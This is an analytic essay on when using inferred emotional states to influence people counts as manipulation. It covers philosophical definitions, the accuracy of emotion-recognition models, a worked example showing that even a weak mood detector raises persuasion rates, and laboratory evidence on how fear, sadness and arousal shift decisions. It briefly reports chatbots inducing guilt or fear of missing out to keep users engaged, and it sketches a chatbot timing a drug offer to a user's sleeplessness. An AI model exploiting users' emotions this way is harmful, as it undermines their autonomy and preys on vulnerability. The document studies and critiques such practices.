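# Inferred emotional states and what counts as manipulation by AI

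## Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

An inferred emotional state is an estimate of a person's feelings that someone else makes, usually with software, from signals the person did not give for that purpose. The signals may be the wording of a message, a tone of voice, a facial expression, a heart rate or a habit of late-night scrolling. A company can use this estimate for targeting, which means choosing whom to influence, when, or with what message, based on what it knows or infers about them.

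Using inferred emotional states to influence people raises two questions. The empirical question is whether knowing what people feel, fear or lack gives real power over what they choose. The philosophical question, which has recently become a legal one too, is when using that power counts as manipulation rather than persuasion, help or ordinary social influence. Influence can be effective without being manipulative. For example, a doctor who notices that a patient is frightened and slows down to explain may change the patient's mind entirely without manipulating anyone. A clumsy attempt to exploit a lonely person, however, may be manipulative even if it changes nothing.

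### Ways of influencing people

Rational persuasion means influencing someone with honest reasons and evidence that they can weigh. In *Defining Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2025) gives the example of someone who persuades you to buy a particular car by offering good reasons to think it will suit your needs. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that rational persuasion works only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny.

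Coercion is influence by force, or by threats that leave no acceptable alternative. The standard example is a robber who demands your money or your life. Most of the philosophical difficulty is in telling threats from offers. According to Kiener, in *Coercion*, a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off for refusing and an offer is a proposal to make them better off for agreeing, so whether a proposal counts as a threat depends on what situation it is compared with. Robert Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does as he is told. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Joel Feinberg thought that even a real offer could coerce, as when a millionaire will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the mother has sex with him.

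Deception is intentionally causing a false belief. Lying is one way to do it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) lists others, such as wearing a wedding ring when one is not married. A true statement can also deceive. Suppose John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week, and she truthfully answers that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks. If she had a date with him last night and answers this way so that John will believe she hasn't seen him, she deceives John when he believes it.

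A nudge is a change in how options are presented that steers choice without removing options or changing incentives much. A cafeteria manager who puts the fruit at eye level is nudging, and so is a surgeon who says an operation has a 90% survival rate rather than an equally accurate 10% fatality rate. Defenders of nudges often argue that some influence is unavoidable, since something has to go at eye level and the surgeon has to mention one figure first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) responds that passengers in a crowded subway car will inevitably bump into each other, but that this does not permit anyone to bump a rival candidate out of the door on the way to a job interview. Similarly, a chatbot has to answer an unhappy user in some tone, but that does not settle which tones its makers may choose, or for what purpose.

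Manipulation is harder to define. Most discussions start by treating it broadly, as influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually find objectionable. Sunstein recalls that his grandmother, trying to get his mother to make the long trip to Pittsburgh, told her, "We'll probably die soon." His grandmother was not trying to deceive his mother and did not force her, but his mother still felt manipulated.

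Writers disagree about how manipulation relates to persuasion and deception. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion, and deception as a special case of manipulation. For law and policy, Sunstein prefers a definition of manipulation that excludes lies and deception. Some writers consider an influence manipulative because it is hidden, others because it induces a mistake or applies pressure. Two studies that count "manipulative" messages may therefore be counting different things if they use different definitions.

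### Tactics that work through feeling

*The Ethics of Manipulation*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opens with an example in which Irving wants Tonya to change her plans and his honest arguments have failed. It lists ten tactics he might try next, more than half of which work through her emotions. He can make her feel guilty about her preference (a guilt trip). He can heighten a fear she already has about her plan until she gives it up. He can make clear that he will sulk or withdraw his friendship if she goes ahead, which most people would call emotional blackmail. Or he can put her in a mood that makes his option look more fitting than it is.

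Sunstein demonstrated the first of these in an interview, the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026). Asked to define manipulation, he said that he had worked on his book for fifteen years, would be dispirited if people found it unconvincing, and had two children and two dogs and did not know how he would cope. None of this had any bearing on the book's quality, and he then pointed out that he had just manipulated his audience.

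Emotional blackmail is close to coercion. Irving is threatening Tonya, since he proposes to leave her worse off if she refuses. His threat falls short of coercion because people can usually bear to lose a sulky friend, but this is much less clear for someone with only one friend. The same words can constrain a person more if that person is already isolated, which is one reason why knowledge of someone's emotional situation matters.

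Influence through feeling is not always manipulation. Sunstein describes a teenager who cries when her mother says she will miss the school play. If the tears are real, the mother learns from them how much the play matters to her daughter, which she needs to know. If the girl is faking, she is deceiving and manipulating her mother, though the two cases look the same from outside. The distinction is hard to apply to a system that generates expressions of sadness or affection, because it is unclear what would make those expressions sincere.

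### Which influences are manipulative, and when they are wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the identification question, which is what influences count as manipulative, from the evaluation question, which is when and why manipulation is wrong. Few philosophers merge the two by defining manipulation as wrongful influence. Under that definition, people would have to decide whether a message was wrong before they could call it manipulative, so its being manipulative could never be a reason for thinking it wrong.

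The definition of manipulation and the view of when it is wrong constrain each other. Suppose manipulation is any influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and that it is always wrong, whatever the consequences. Then wearing a good suit to an interview is wrong, since one day's clothes are hardly evidence of anything. Almost nobody accepts this, so at least one of the assumptions must be rejected.

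If Tonya is a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, most people think her interrogator, Irving, may play on her feelings to find it. Perhaps this is because manipulation is always pro tanto wrong, meaning wrong to some extent, but the lives at stake outweigh the wrong. Or perhaps there is only a presumption against manipulation, which doesn't hold in this case. If Irving also has an equally effective method that isn't manipulative, only the first view implies that he has a moral reason to use it. Marcia Baron combines the two views. She thinks playing on an audience's emotions in a theatre is not wrong at all, while other manipulation is wrong but can be outweighed. Shlomo Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad. For example, he counts calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means to make a conversation go more smoothly as manipulation, but sees little wrong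 with it.

Cohen's example is close to what a soothing chatbot does. If "manipulation" is used as broadly as he uses it, such conversations contain a lot of it, but applying the word does little to settle whether the influence is objectionable. A critic who claims that a product "manipulates" its users therefore also needs to explain what is bad about the influence.

The discussion so far concerns ordinary manipulation. The literature on free will also uses the word for the wholesale reprogramming of a person's mind by brain engineering, brainwashing or supernatural means. Philosophers commonly think that such global manipulation would take away the victim's free will. An app that learns when its users are lonely does not reprogram them in this way. They still make choices, and the effect to measure is how much the app changes how likely they are to make a particular choice.

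### States, traits and vulnerabilities

An emotional state is a passing condition such as fear, sadness, loneliness or arousal, whereas a psychological trait is a lasting disposition such as extraversion or impulsiveness. An advertiser can estimate a trait once and use the estimate for years, but a state may have passed by the time the message arrives.

Sunstein recounts two episodes that fall on either side of this line. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained the data of about 87 million Facebook users through a personality quiz and built psychological profiles from it, mostly of traits, in the hope of influencing votes. A former employee said the aim was to "target their inner demons". In 2012 Facebook's own researchers experimented on emotional states. For a week they altered the feeds of 689,003 users, showing some fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones. People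 who saw fewer negative posts then wrote fewer negative posts themselves, and the same held for positive ones.

A vulnerability is a condition that makes a person easier to influence against their interests or considered judgement. It may be a state, such as panic, a trait, such as impulsiveness, or neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a lack of social and political power, and financial or social desperation. It also notes that some tactics create the weakness they exploit. For example, gaslighting makes people doubt their own judgement, which makes them easier to gaslight again.

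Not every strong feeling is a vulnerability. Fear of a real danger may help someone decide better, and Sunstein quotes the philosopher Robert Noggle's view that raising a person's fear of a danger they have underestimated does not seem manipulative.

The philosopher Anne Barnhill adds to a checklist that Sunstein reproduces a distinction between influences that play on one particular person's weaknesses and influences that play on the weaknesses of people in general. When American banks urged customers not to "lose" their overdraft protection, an expensive service, they relied on nearly everyone disliking losses more than they like equal gains. They did not need to know anything about individual customers. Inferred emotional states are supposed to let AI play on individual weaknesses too, so a fair test of their power has to compare a targeted message with a good generic one rather than with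 no message.

### Choosing the moment, matching the message, inducing the mood

Someone who knows how another person feels can use that knowledge in three ways. Timing is detecting an emotional state to choose when to deliver a message. Matching is fitting the message to the state the person is already in. Inducing is creating an emotional state in the person.

Liu (2026), in *AI与人丨聊天机器人正悄然左右人类选择*, a Chinese newspaper article that draws on a piece in The Conversation, describes an imaginary exchange that illustrates the differences between timing, matching and inducing. A user tells a chatbot about sleeping badly. The chatbot replies that this is common when a relationship is under strain, mentions a new sleeping drug that would cost only $15 after insurance, and offers an online appointment at two the next afternoon, when the user's calendar is free. Raising the drug on a bad night rather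 than a good one is timing, and comforting the user while making the offer is matching. If the chatbot had first dwelt on what sleeplessness does to the heart to alarm the user into booking, that would have been inducing. Liu reports that vendors admit to matching, saying that their systems can gauge mood from text, voice or face and adjust the persuasion to suit. The article adds that a system might cultivate a mood on purpose, and mentions research in which chatbots stirred up guilt or the fear of missing out to keep users who were trying to end a conversation.

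Of the three uses, timing and matching require the software to read the person correctly. Inducing does not strictly require this, since Irving can make Tonya feel guilty without any sensor, though he could use a reading of her mood to check whether it had worked. But inducing does require the new mood to affect a decision. Sunstein remarks in a note that cheering someone up, say by taking them to lunch, is not manipulation if one is not trying to influence their choices. The Facebook experiment showed that a platform could change the emotional tone of what people wrote, but did not establish whether they then bought, voted or did anything else differently.

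None of the three is sinister in itself. For example, a friend waits for a calm moment to raise a difficult subject, and a nurse speaks more softly to a scared patient.

### Why AI raises the question anew

Conversational AI can adapt to each person at every turn of a conversation, at low cost and for many people at once. A good salesperson also reads a customer and adapts from sentence to sentence, but only with one customer at a time, and has to be paid. A television advertisement reaches millions of people but cannot adapt to any of them. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a study of AI avatars that promote sustainable behaviour, lists adaptive questioning and personalisation among the features that conversation adds to older persuasive technology, but cautions that the effects vary across beliefs, intentions and behaviour. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), on social robots, describes a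 loop in which a user's responses update the system's model of that user, so that influence can build up over long-term use. Hundreds of millions of people already encounter AI-generated content every day, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

There is now little doubt that AI can persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, in which AI systems beat championship debaters, professional canvassers and the winners of a persuasion tournament. In one experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. The researchers traced the advantage to the speed and quantity of information. When they held the AI to human typing speed and message length, coached experts could match it. This is strong evidence that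 providing a lot of information quickly helps to persuade people, but it is little evidence of how much knowing what someone feels would help.

Bengio and colleagues find that people who interact with AI for longer and in more personal ways are more likely to find it persuasive, but that evidence of such effects outside the laboratory remains limited. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) suggests that detailed behavioural profiles could make emotional manipulation feasible at scale, with each person's choices arranged in ways that are hard to notice or contest. Inferred emotional states could have that effect only if software reads them correctly and they affect the person's choices.

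## How machines infer emotional and psychological states

Software that adapts to people's feelings usually works in four steps. It records a signal, such as a voice or a pattern of clicks, and reduces it to features, which are measurable properties such as pitch, word choice or the position of the eyebrows. It then uses the features to estimate what the person feels, and changes its output to suit the estimate. In *From knowing too little to knowing too much*, the philosopher Lydia Farina mentions a film that uses such software, *Before We Disappear* (2024). The software analyses spectators' faces during the film, estimates their moods and selects one of three endings.

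Almost anything a person does near a device can be a signal of their emotional state. Farina lists text, clicks, scrolling speed and eye movements as well as faces. In *Emotional Privacy*, a doctoral thesis on emotion recognition technology, Prégent (2026) adds voice, gait and brain activity, and mentions wristbands that track moods and cars that monitor their drivers. Heart rate, pupil size and the time of day could also be signals. A message sent at three in the morning is weak evidence of unhappiness, but it is stronger evidence if the same person's replies have also become shorter.

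*A Comprehensive Review of Multimodal Facial State Analysis* (2026) distinguishes systems that choose a named emotion, such as happiness or surprise, from systems that rate the person's state on two scales, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited). Different signals inform different scales. A racing heart suggests high arousal but fits both terror and delight, so a system that also has the person's words can infer more than one that has only their pulse.

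### Naming a mood and adapting to one

An emotion classifier is a program that sorts inputs into fixed emotion categories. It outputs a label, and another part of the product decides what to do with that label. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) gives models a classification task, showing them a face and asking them to choose among eight labels. For one face whose correct label was "sadness", one model answered "neutral" and another "surprise".

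In ordinary conversation, a language model can respond to a user's sadness without any step that labels the user as sad. It generates each word of its reply from the whole conversation so far, including the user's tone. Someone who writes "can't sleep again, whatever" will probably get a gentler answer than someone who asks cheerfully about sleep, because the human writing the model learned from contains the same pattern.

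Adaptation is harder to inspect when a chatbot responds to a user's tone without recording emotion labels. An auditor can check how a company used a database of labels, but such a chatbot may leave only its conversations to examine. The evidence on accuracy is also harder to interpret, because researchers usually test a language model by asking it to name or score an emotion, and a model could do poorly at that while still adjusting its tone quite well.

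### What a face shows

Researchers have long disputed whether faces reveal emotions at all. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and her colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 published findings on facial movement and emotion. Barrett told the Waisman Center (2019), a research centre at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, that people scowl only about 25% of the time when they are angry. They may instead cry, smile or widen their eyes, and they also scowl when they are concentrating. Pocket's *Facial expressions do not reveal emotions* gives a figure of about 35%, which is still a minority of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a summary of the review, adds that Trobriand Islanders took the expression supposed to show fear as a sign that someone meant to attack.

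Later studies support parts of both sides. According to *Faking It Isn't Making It*, a review of research on expressions, most researchers agree that some displays accompany particular emotions more often than chance, but the link is weak and variable. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios and found that only three of 13 emotion categories (fear, happiness and surprise) had even moderately reliable and specific expressions. *More than just smiling*, which is more favourable to face reading, elicited 22 positive emotions and found distinctive facial patterns for 17, though some of the 17 shared a pattern with one other emotion. One of the 17 was schadenfreude, which *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* lists among the emotions that seem to have no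 distinctive facial expression.

A facial expression can be an unreliable sign of emotion and still carry some information. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a man is angry 10% of the time and scowls during 25% of his angry moments and 5% of the others. When he scowls, the probability that he is angry rises from 10% to about 36%. That is too weak for a border guard to act on, but it might be enough for an advertiser choosing between two advertisements.

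### How accurate the estimates are

An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as the right answer. Many datasets use onlookers' judgements of how someone seems to feel, so a system can score well by matching those judgements. Several recent studies have used the person's own account instead, and their accuracy figures are mostly lower.

El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, measured the gap between how speakers feel and how they seem to others. They trained models on podcast recordings labelled by onlookers, then tested them on unscripted monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings straight afterwards. On a scale where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the audio model scored 0.48 for arousal against onlookers' labels but only 0.03 against the speakers' own ratings. For valence, most models scored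 around 0.3 against the speakers' ratings. The human onlookers did no better, so the models had roughly the same limits as the people whose labels they learned from.

Agreement on valence was much higher, between 0.6 and 0.8, when speakers talked about something that mattered to them personally. The researchers used a language model to identify what mattered to each speaker and checked only a tenth of its results, so the finding needs repeating. If it holds, people's emotions are easiest to infer when they talk about subjects where they have the most at stake.

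Results for written text are similar. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 social media users to label the emotions in 729 of their own posts, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". The researchers then measured how well language models and other people identified those emotions, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed emotions and false ones. Language models did better than people but still poorly, scoring 0.40. Human readers who matched the author's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, and those who differed from the author scored 0.28.

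In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) collected more than 33,000 Reddit posts, blanked out the word each writer had used for their own feeling, and asked models to fill the gap. The posts contained 251 different emotion words. The models had low accuracy at finding the exact word, though some identified the basic emotion behind it. That may be enough for someone who only wants to adapt a message.

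Those two studies measured single posts, but a company that times its messages needs to know whether someone feels worse today than usual. *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring that. Each day for about two weeks, 108 people recorded a one-minute diary and completed a questionnaire about symptoms such as worry and withdrawal. Six language models scored the transcripts, and the researchers averaged the scores. The average correlation with the questionnaires was 0.42 for differences between people and 0.28 for one person's day-to-day changes, where 1 would be a perfect match. For negative feelings, the day-to-day correlation was 0.43. The researchers note that friends, relatives and clinicians agree with people's self-reports about as well as the models did on differences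 between people. But the diary prompt asked participants how they had felt, so the transcripts reveal more than most of what people type into a search box or a shop's chat window.

Results on inferring personality traits conflict. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) reports correlations with self-reports of about 0.25 to 0.40 in earlier work on Facebook posts and other writing. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, found stronger agreement when seven language models scored recorded streams of thought and daily video diaries. This agreement equalled or exceeded the usual benchmarks, which include the agreement between people's self-descriptions and the ratings of those who know them. The University of Michigan's announcement, *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, said that AI could judge personality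 as well as or better than close friends and family, but acknowledged that the study had not directly compared the two.

*Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on interviews with 518 people who had also filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire. GPT-5 mini, given only instructions, performed poorly, with a correlation of at most 0.16 on any trait. After the researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini on part of the data, it reached 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness on people it had not seen, but it could not predict openness at all. The interviewees included firefighters, students and patients with multiple sclerosis, and the questions differed between groups, so the trained model may have learned partly to recognise the group and predict its average score. The short questionnaire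 was also an imprecise measure of personality, especially of openness.

A company could easily mistake a model's consistency for accuracy. In an earlier study of the same interviews, *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) found that a model gave nearly the same trait scores each time they ran it, although no model's scores correlated with self-reports above 0.27. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026), which inferred profiles from real chatbot logs, warns that such profiles can be wrong about any individual and that nobody should use them to target or manipulate people.

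All these studies tested models older than the best ones of late 2026, so current systems may do better. But no model can detect a feeling that left no trace in what the person said.

### Why a weak detector can still pay

Errors that would be serious when judging one person matter less when choosing messages for a crowd. In an invented example, a platform has 10,000 users, of whom 30% are low and 70% are calm. Message A persuades 20% of the low users and 10% of the calm ones. Message B persuades 8% of the low users and 14% of the calm ones. The platform can send everyone the same message, or send A to the users a detector labels low and B to the rest.

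| Strategy | Low users persuaded | Calm users persuaded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to everyone | 3,000 × 20% = 600 | 7,000 × 10% = 700 | 1,300 (13.0%) |
| B to everyone | 3,000 × 8% = 240 | 7,000 × 14% = 980 | 1,220 (12.2%) |
| Detector right 75% of the time in each group | 2,250 × 20% + 750 × 8% = 510 | 5,250 × 14% + 1,750 × 10% = 910 | 1,420 (14.2%) |
| Perfect detector | 3,000 × 20% = 600 | 7,000 × 14% = 980 | 1,580 (15.8%) |

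The imperfect detector labels 4,000 people as low, but 1,750 of them, about 44%, are calm. Choosing messages with it still persuades 120 more users than sending everyone the best single message, which is over two fifths of the gain from a perfect detector.

The general rule is to choose, for each signal x, the message m that makes this sum as large as possible:

Σₛ P(s|x) × r(m,s)

Here s ranges over the possible states, P(s|x) is the probability of state s given signal x, and r(m,s) is the response rate to message m in state s. In the example, a user the detector labels "low" has a 56.25% chance of being low. Message A should therefore persuade 0.5625 × 20% + 0.4375 × 10% = 15.6% of these users, compared with 10.6% for B. Only 12.5% of users labeled "calm" are low, so B should persuade more of them, 13.25% compared with 11.25% for A.

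Weak inference does not always make persuasion more effective. If the detector is right a fraction q of the time in each group, following its labels persuades 9.4% + 6.4% × q of users, which beats sending message A to everyone only when q is above 56.25%. Even an accurate detector would not help if one message worked better on both groups, because the gain comes from messages whose effects differ between moods. Whether real messages differ this much is an empirical question.

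If estimates and self-reports both follow bell curves, the measured correlations of 0.28, 0.43 and 0.72 correspond roughly to placing 59%, 64% and 75% of cases on the correct side of the midpoint. In the example, messages chosen using detectors with those accuracies would persuade 13.2%, 13.5% and 14.2% of users. At the accuracy researchers have measured for day-to-day moods, the gain over the best single message would be half a percentage point or less. An individual user wouldn't notice the difference, but it could be worth a lot to a company that sends millions of messages.

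The platform doesn't need to estimate or represent anyone's mood to build a system that would exploit low moods. It can record how users with each signal responded to each message, and learn to predict responses directly from the signals.

### Knowing too little and knowing too much

Farina describes two problems with automated emotion recognition. The first, "knowing too little", concerns systems that cannot reliably recognise emotions outside the laboratory. Such a system could not be used to manipulate people efficiently, partly because the manipulator could not tell whether an attempt had worked. The second, "knowing too much", concerns a future system that accurately recognises a particular person's emotions and can predict what that person does when feeling them. Farina imagines a recommender that has learned that a user stays online longer when angry, and so shows articles like those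 that angered the user before. The fear is that such a system would interfere with people's capacity to reflect on their own motives.

Farina thinks solving the first problem may create the second. For example, engineers can improve accuracy by training a system on one person's everyday expressions, but this also gives the system more detailed information about that person.

The worked example suggests that a system can have both problems at once. A platform may have too little data on any one user to tell what she feels, but enough on its users as a group to influence more of them. It doesn't have to confirm that she became angry, because it can measure how long she stayed. Farina accepts in a footnote that manipulation is already possible if current tools recognise emotions in some cases and can link them to behaviour.

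### Emotional privacy and mistaken inferences

Prégent asks what would happen to social life if emotion recognition worked as intended, whereas most critics object to its present faults. The question matters for laws such as the EU's AI Act, which restricts some uses of the technology. If inaccuracy were the only reason for such restrictions, the case for them would weaken as errors became rarer and disappear once the technology was accurate enough.

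Prégent defends emotional privacy because it lets people preserve the way they present themselves and keep their different social roles apart, and because it supports social cohesion. A nurse who hides her irritation from a difficult patient is not deceiving him in any way he should resent. If his glasses displayed her mood, she would lose something that helps her do her job well. Prégent holds that a moral right to emotional privacy protects a distinct kind of interest, and considers it alongside accounts of privacy as control over information and as limited access to it.

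Prégent assumes accurate systems, which leaves open whether an inaccurate inference can also wrong a person. If privacy is strictly about access to personal information, such an inference does not seem to violate it. A camera that labels a contented commuter "sad" has not gained access to any sadness, because there was none. If privacy means control, the answer is less clear, because the commuter had no say in the reading, but it revealed no true information about his feelings.

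A person whose emotions are misread by software may have a complaint because the error interferes with their control over how they present themselves. An employer who believes the software's report that a calm applicant is anxious will treat her as anxious, and she cannot prevent this by hiding her feelings, because she is not anxious. A false reading can therefore damage the interest that emotional privacy protects even when it reveals nothing. If the company recorded her face or voice for this purpose without her consent, she can also object to the recording, whether or not the estimate was right.

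Other complaints concern how people are treated after the inference rather than their privacy. In the worked example, the detector mistakes 750 users who feel low for calm ones and sends them the message meant for calm people. If the messages were offers of help rather than advertisements, some people in distress would get the wrong one.

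## How an emotional state changes a person's decisions

Knowing someone's mood helps a persuader only if the mood affects what that person does. A mood might change how likely a person thinks some outcome is, how much they want something, or how closely they examine what they hear. Psychologists usually test such effects by putting people into a mood in the laboratory and then giving them a choice.

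### Feelings about the decision and feelings from elsewhere

*The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Vastfjall, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes integral emotions, which are part of how a person sees one of the options in a decision, from incidental emotions, which have nothing to do with the options. A patient's dread of an operation is integral to her decision about whether to have it, while her lingering anger about a parking ticket is incidental. A company that times its messages to a person's mood relies mostly on incidental emotion, because the mood usually has nothing to do with its product.

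Incidental emotions could affect decisions because people often mistake them for reactions to whatever they are judging, a pattern Pham found across several fields in *Emotion and Rationality*. The most famous demonstration has not held up well. In 1983 Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore reported that students surveyed by telephone were more satisfied with their lives on sunny days than on rainy days, unless the caller had drawn their attention to the weather. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, points out that the difference was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, larger than the gap of about 1.5 between recently married and recently widowed people. Later researchers found essentially no effect of weather in 90,000 Australian survey responses or in a sample of a million Americans. Simonsohn adds that this does not refute the theory. Weather has only a tiny effect on mood anyway, so an advertiser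 who used rain to infer sadness would probably gain nothing.

Ferrer and Ellis (2021), in *Preliminary evidence for differential effects of integral and incidental emotions*, pooled eight experiments with 5,336 people to compare the two kinds of emotion directly. They made participants afraid or angry, then asked about outcomes that either matched the cause of the emotion (integral) or did not (incidental). Integral anger made people think the risks were higher, whereas incidental anger made them seem lower. Even when both kinds of emotion worked in the same direction, the integral kind had the larger effect.

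This suggests that a persuader would gain more by making someone feel something about the product than by catching them in an unrelated mood. It also means that the persuader needs to know what a person is angry about to predict how they will judge a risk.

### Fear and anger

Fear and anger are both unpleasant, high-arousal states, so a system that rates people only on valence and arousal would have trouble telling them apart. Yet the appraisal-tendency framework, developed by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner, predicts that they have opposite effects on risky choices. *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All* explains that fear involves a sense of uncertainty and little control, while anger involves a sense of certainty and control. In Lerner and Keltner's original studies, *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), fearful people judged risks pessimistically and avoided them. Angry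 people were optimistic and took more risks, and their estimates were more like those of happy people.

The evidence is strongest for fear. *The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) combined 68 samples with 9,544 participants and found an average correlation of 0.22 between fear and caution. The average was 0.15 in studies that induced fear rather than measuring existing anxiety. At that correlation, if caution follows a bell curve, a frightened person would be more cautious than a calm one in about 58 of 100 random pairings, compared with 50 by chance. Results varied widely, from −0.52 to 0.84, and in a few studies frightened people took significantly more risk. The average was higher when participants could win something tangible such as money (0.30) than when they could not (0.16), so the effect also appears when choices have consequences.

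Wake and colleagues made two comparisons that matter for targeting. Studies that produced more intense fear did not find more caution, and the effect was about the same when participants supplied their own frightening memories or images (0.17) as when everyone received the same material (0.15). This evidence is weak because the studies also differed in other ways, but it does not support the idea that a more personal fear is more powerful.

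The evidence that other emotions change decisions is weaker. *Emotions and financial risk-taking in the lab* (2023), a meta-analysis of 26 articles, found that fear made people slightly more averse to financial risk, but that anger, sadness and happiness had no effect on average. In experiments with more than 1,900 people, Alempaki and co-authors prompted participants with a positive or a negative experience and found no systematic effect on their willingness to take risks, although participants who felt better did take more risk.

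Lasting tendencies towards fear or anger may predict choices less well than passing states. *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* (Lu, Efendic and Feldman, 2025) repeated three of the 2001 experiments on such tendencies with 780 Americans. The theory's predictions held for how optimistic people were about risks in general, but not for which risks they preferred to take. In *Fear, Anger, and Risk Preference Reversals*, a study of Chinese students, induced fear and anger changed risky choices, but lasting tendencies did not. If this pattern is general, a personality profile could reveal what people expect but little about what they will choose.

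### Sadness and spending

*Heart Strings and Purse Strings* (Lerner, Small and Loewenstein, 2004) tested whether sadness affects decisions about real money. The 199 participants, mostly students, each watched a four-minute film clip of either the death of a boy's mentor, a filthy toilet or fish on a reef. In what looked like a separate study, the researchers gave half of the participants a set of highlighters and asked what price they would sell it for. They showed the set to the other half and asked them to choose between it and various amounts of cash, up to $14. One of these choices then counted for real.

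People usually want more money to give up an object than they would forgo to get it. In a study by Lerner and colleagues, participants who had watched a film about fish wanted an average of $4.80 to sell highlighters they owned, while those without highlighters would forgo an average of $3.70 to get them. Sadness reversed this pattern. Sad owners sold for less, and sad people without highlighters gave up more cash to get them. Disgust, which is also unpleasant, lowered both prices. The researchers had predicted these results on the theory that sadness makes people want to change their circumstances, which they can do by getting something new or getting rid of something old. None of the participants guessed that the researchers were studying the film's effect on prices.

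In *The misery-is-not-miserly effect revisited* (2018), Garg, Williams and Lerner repeated the test with 111 students, different films and a water bottle. Sad students valued the bottle at $6.42 on average and the others at $5.35. Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups, was 0.49 in the original study, 0.40 in the replication and 0.43 for both together. At 0.43, a sad person would name a higher price than a neutral one in about 62 of 100 random pairings.

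This evidence is modest. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.77, the two studies share an author, and Garg and colleagues call for larger tests on people other than North American students. *Misery is not miserly*, by Cryder, Lerner and colleagues, found that sadness raised spending only when people were strongly focused on themselves. Talking about one's own troubles probably creates that focus, so this condition could matter for chatbots, though that is conjecture. In shops, cheerfulness may matter more. Polman's 2025 field study, a replication of Babin and Darden's *Good and bad shopping vibes* (1996), found that happier people spent more.

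### Hot and cold states

George Loewenstein, who co-wrote the highlighter study, also studied the "hot-cold empathy gap", in which people in a calm state underestimate how much hunger, craving or desire will change what they want. In one experiment he cites, heroin addicts who had just received a maintenance dose valued an extra dose, to be given a week later, about half as highly as addicts who were asked shortly before their maintenance dose.

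*The Heat of the Moment* (Ariely and Loewenstein, 2006), the best-known test, asked 35 male students what they found sexually attractive, whether they would have unsafe sex and how far they would go to obtain sex. Most of the men answered once while masturbating and at least once while calm, on different days. On the questions where the researchers expected arousal to matter, average agreement was about 36 out of 100 when the men were calm and 53 when they were aroused. However, the men only described what they would do, and nobody observed their behavior.

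Imhoff and Schmidt, in *Sexual Disinhibition under Sexual Arousal*, noticed that the aroused men in the original study had a more complicated task. They may therefore have answered carelessly, which would also have moved their answers towards the middle of the scale. To test this, Imhoff and Schmidt played erotic or neutral stories to men and women in two experiments, with 84 and 86 participants. Arousal again changed answers to questions about sex, but not answers about other uninhibited behaviour, which carelessness would have changed too. *Love on the Brain*, a replication with 91 people, also found an effect, but a smaller one than the original study.

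Arousal seems to strengthen one particular desire more than it weakens judgement in general. *Arousal and Economic Decision Making* (Jahedi, Deck and Ariely, 2016) found that arousing images had a negligible effect on most economic choices. However, Ariely and Loewenstein mention in a footnote that their aroused participants were also more short-sighted and took more risks in hypothetical choices about money.

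People also have trouble predicting their own choices in matters other than sex. *Failures in Forecasting* reports an experiment in which people said how much more of a tedious task they would do, some while fresh and others while tired. Fresh observers who had done the task themselves substantially overestimated how much tired workers would agree to do, and workers also mispredicted their own future willingness. A user who agrees at noon to receive offers at midnight may make the same mistake, and so may a well-rested designer who decides that the offers are easy to ignore.

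Loneliness, like arousal, may mainly strengthen the desire for whatever would relieve it. A lonely person would then care more about company and approval but be no easier to fool about unrelated facts, such as share prices. Such a person might accept a chatbot's suggestion because refusing would feel like letting down the only one who listens. This idea extends findings about arousal, and experiments on loneliness would need to confirm it.

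### Mood and scrutiny

Psychologists have long suspected that moods also affect how carefully people think. On this view, people rely on first impressions when a good mood signals that all is well, and look more closely when a bad mood signals trouble. A weak argument should then work better on a cheerful listener. A sad person who pays more for a water bottle might also be more likely to notice errors in the salesman's figures.

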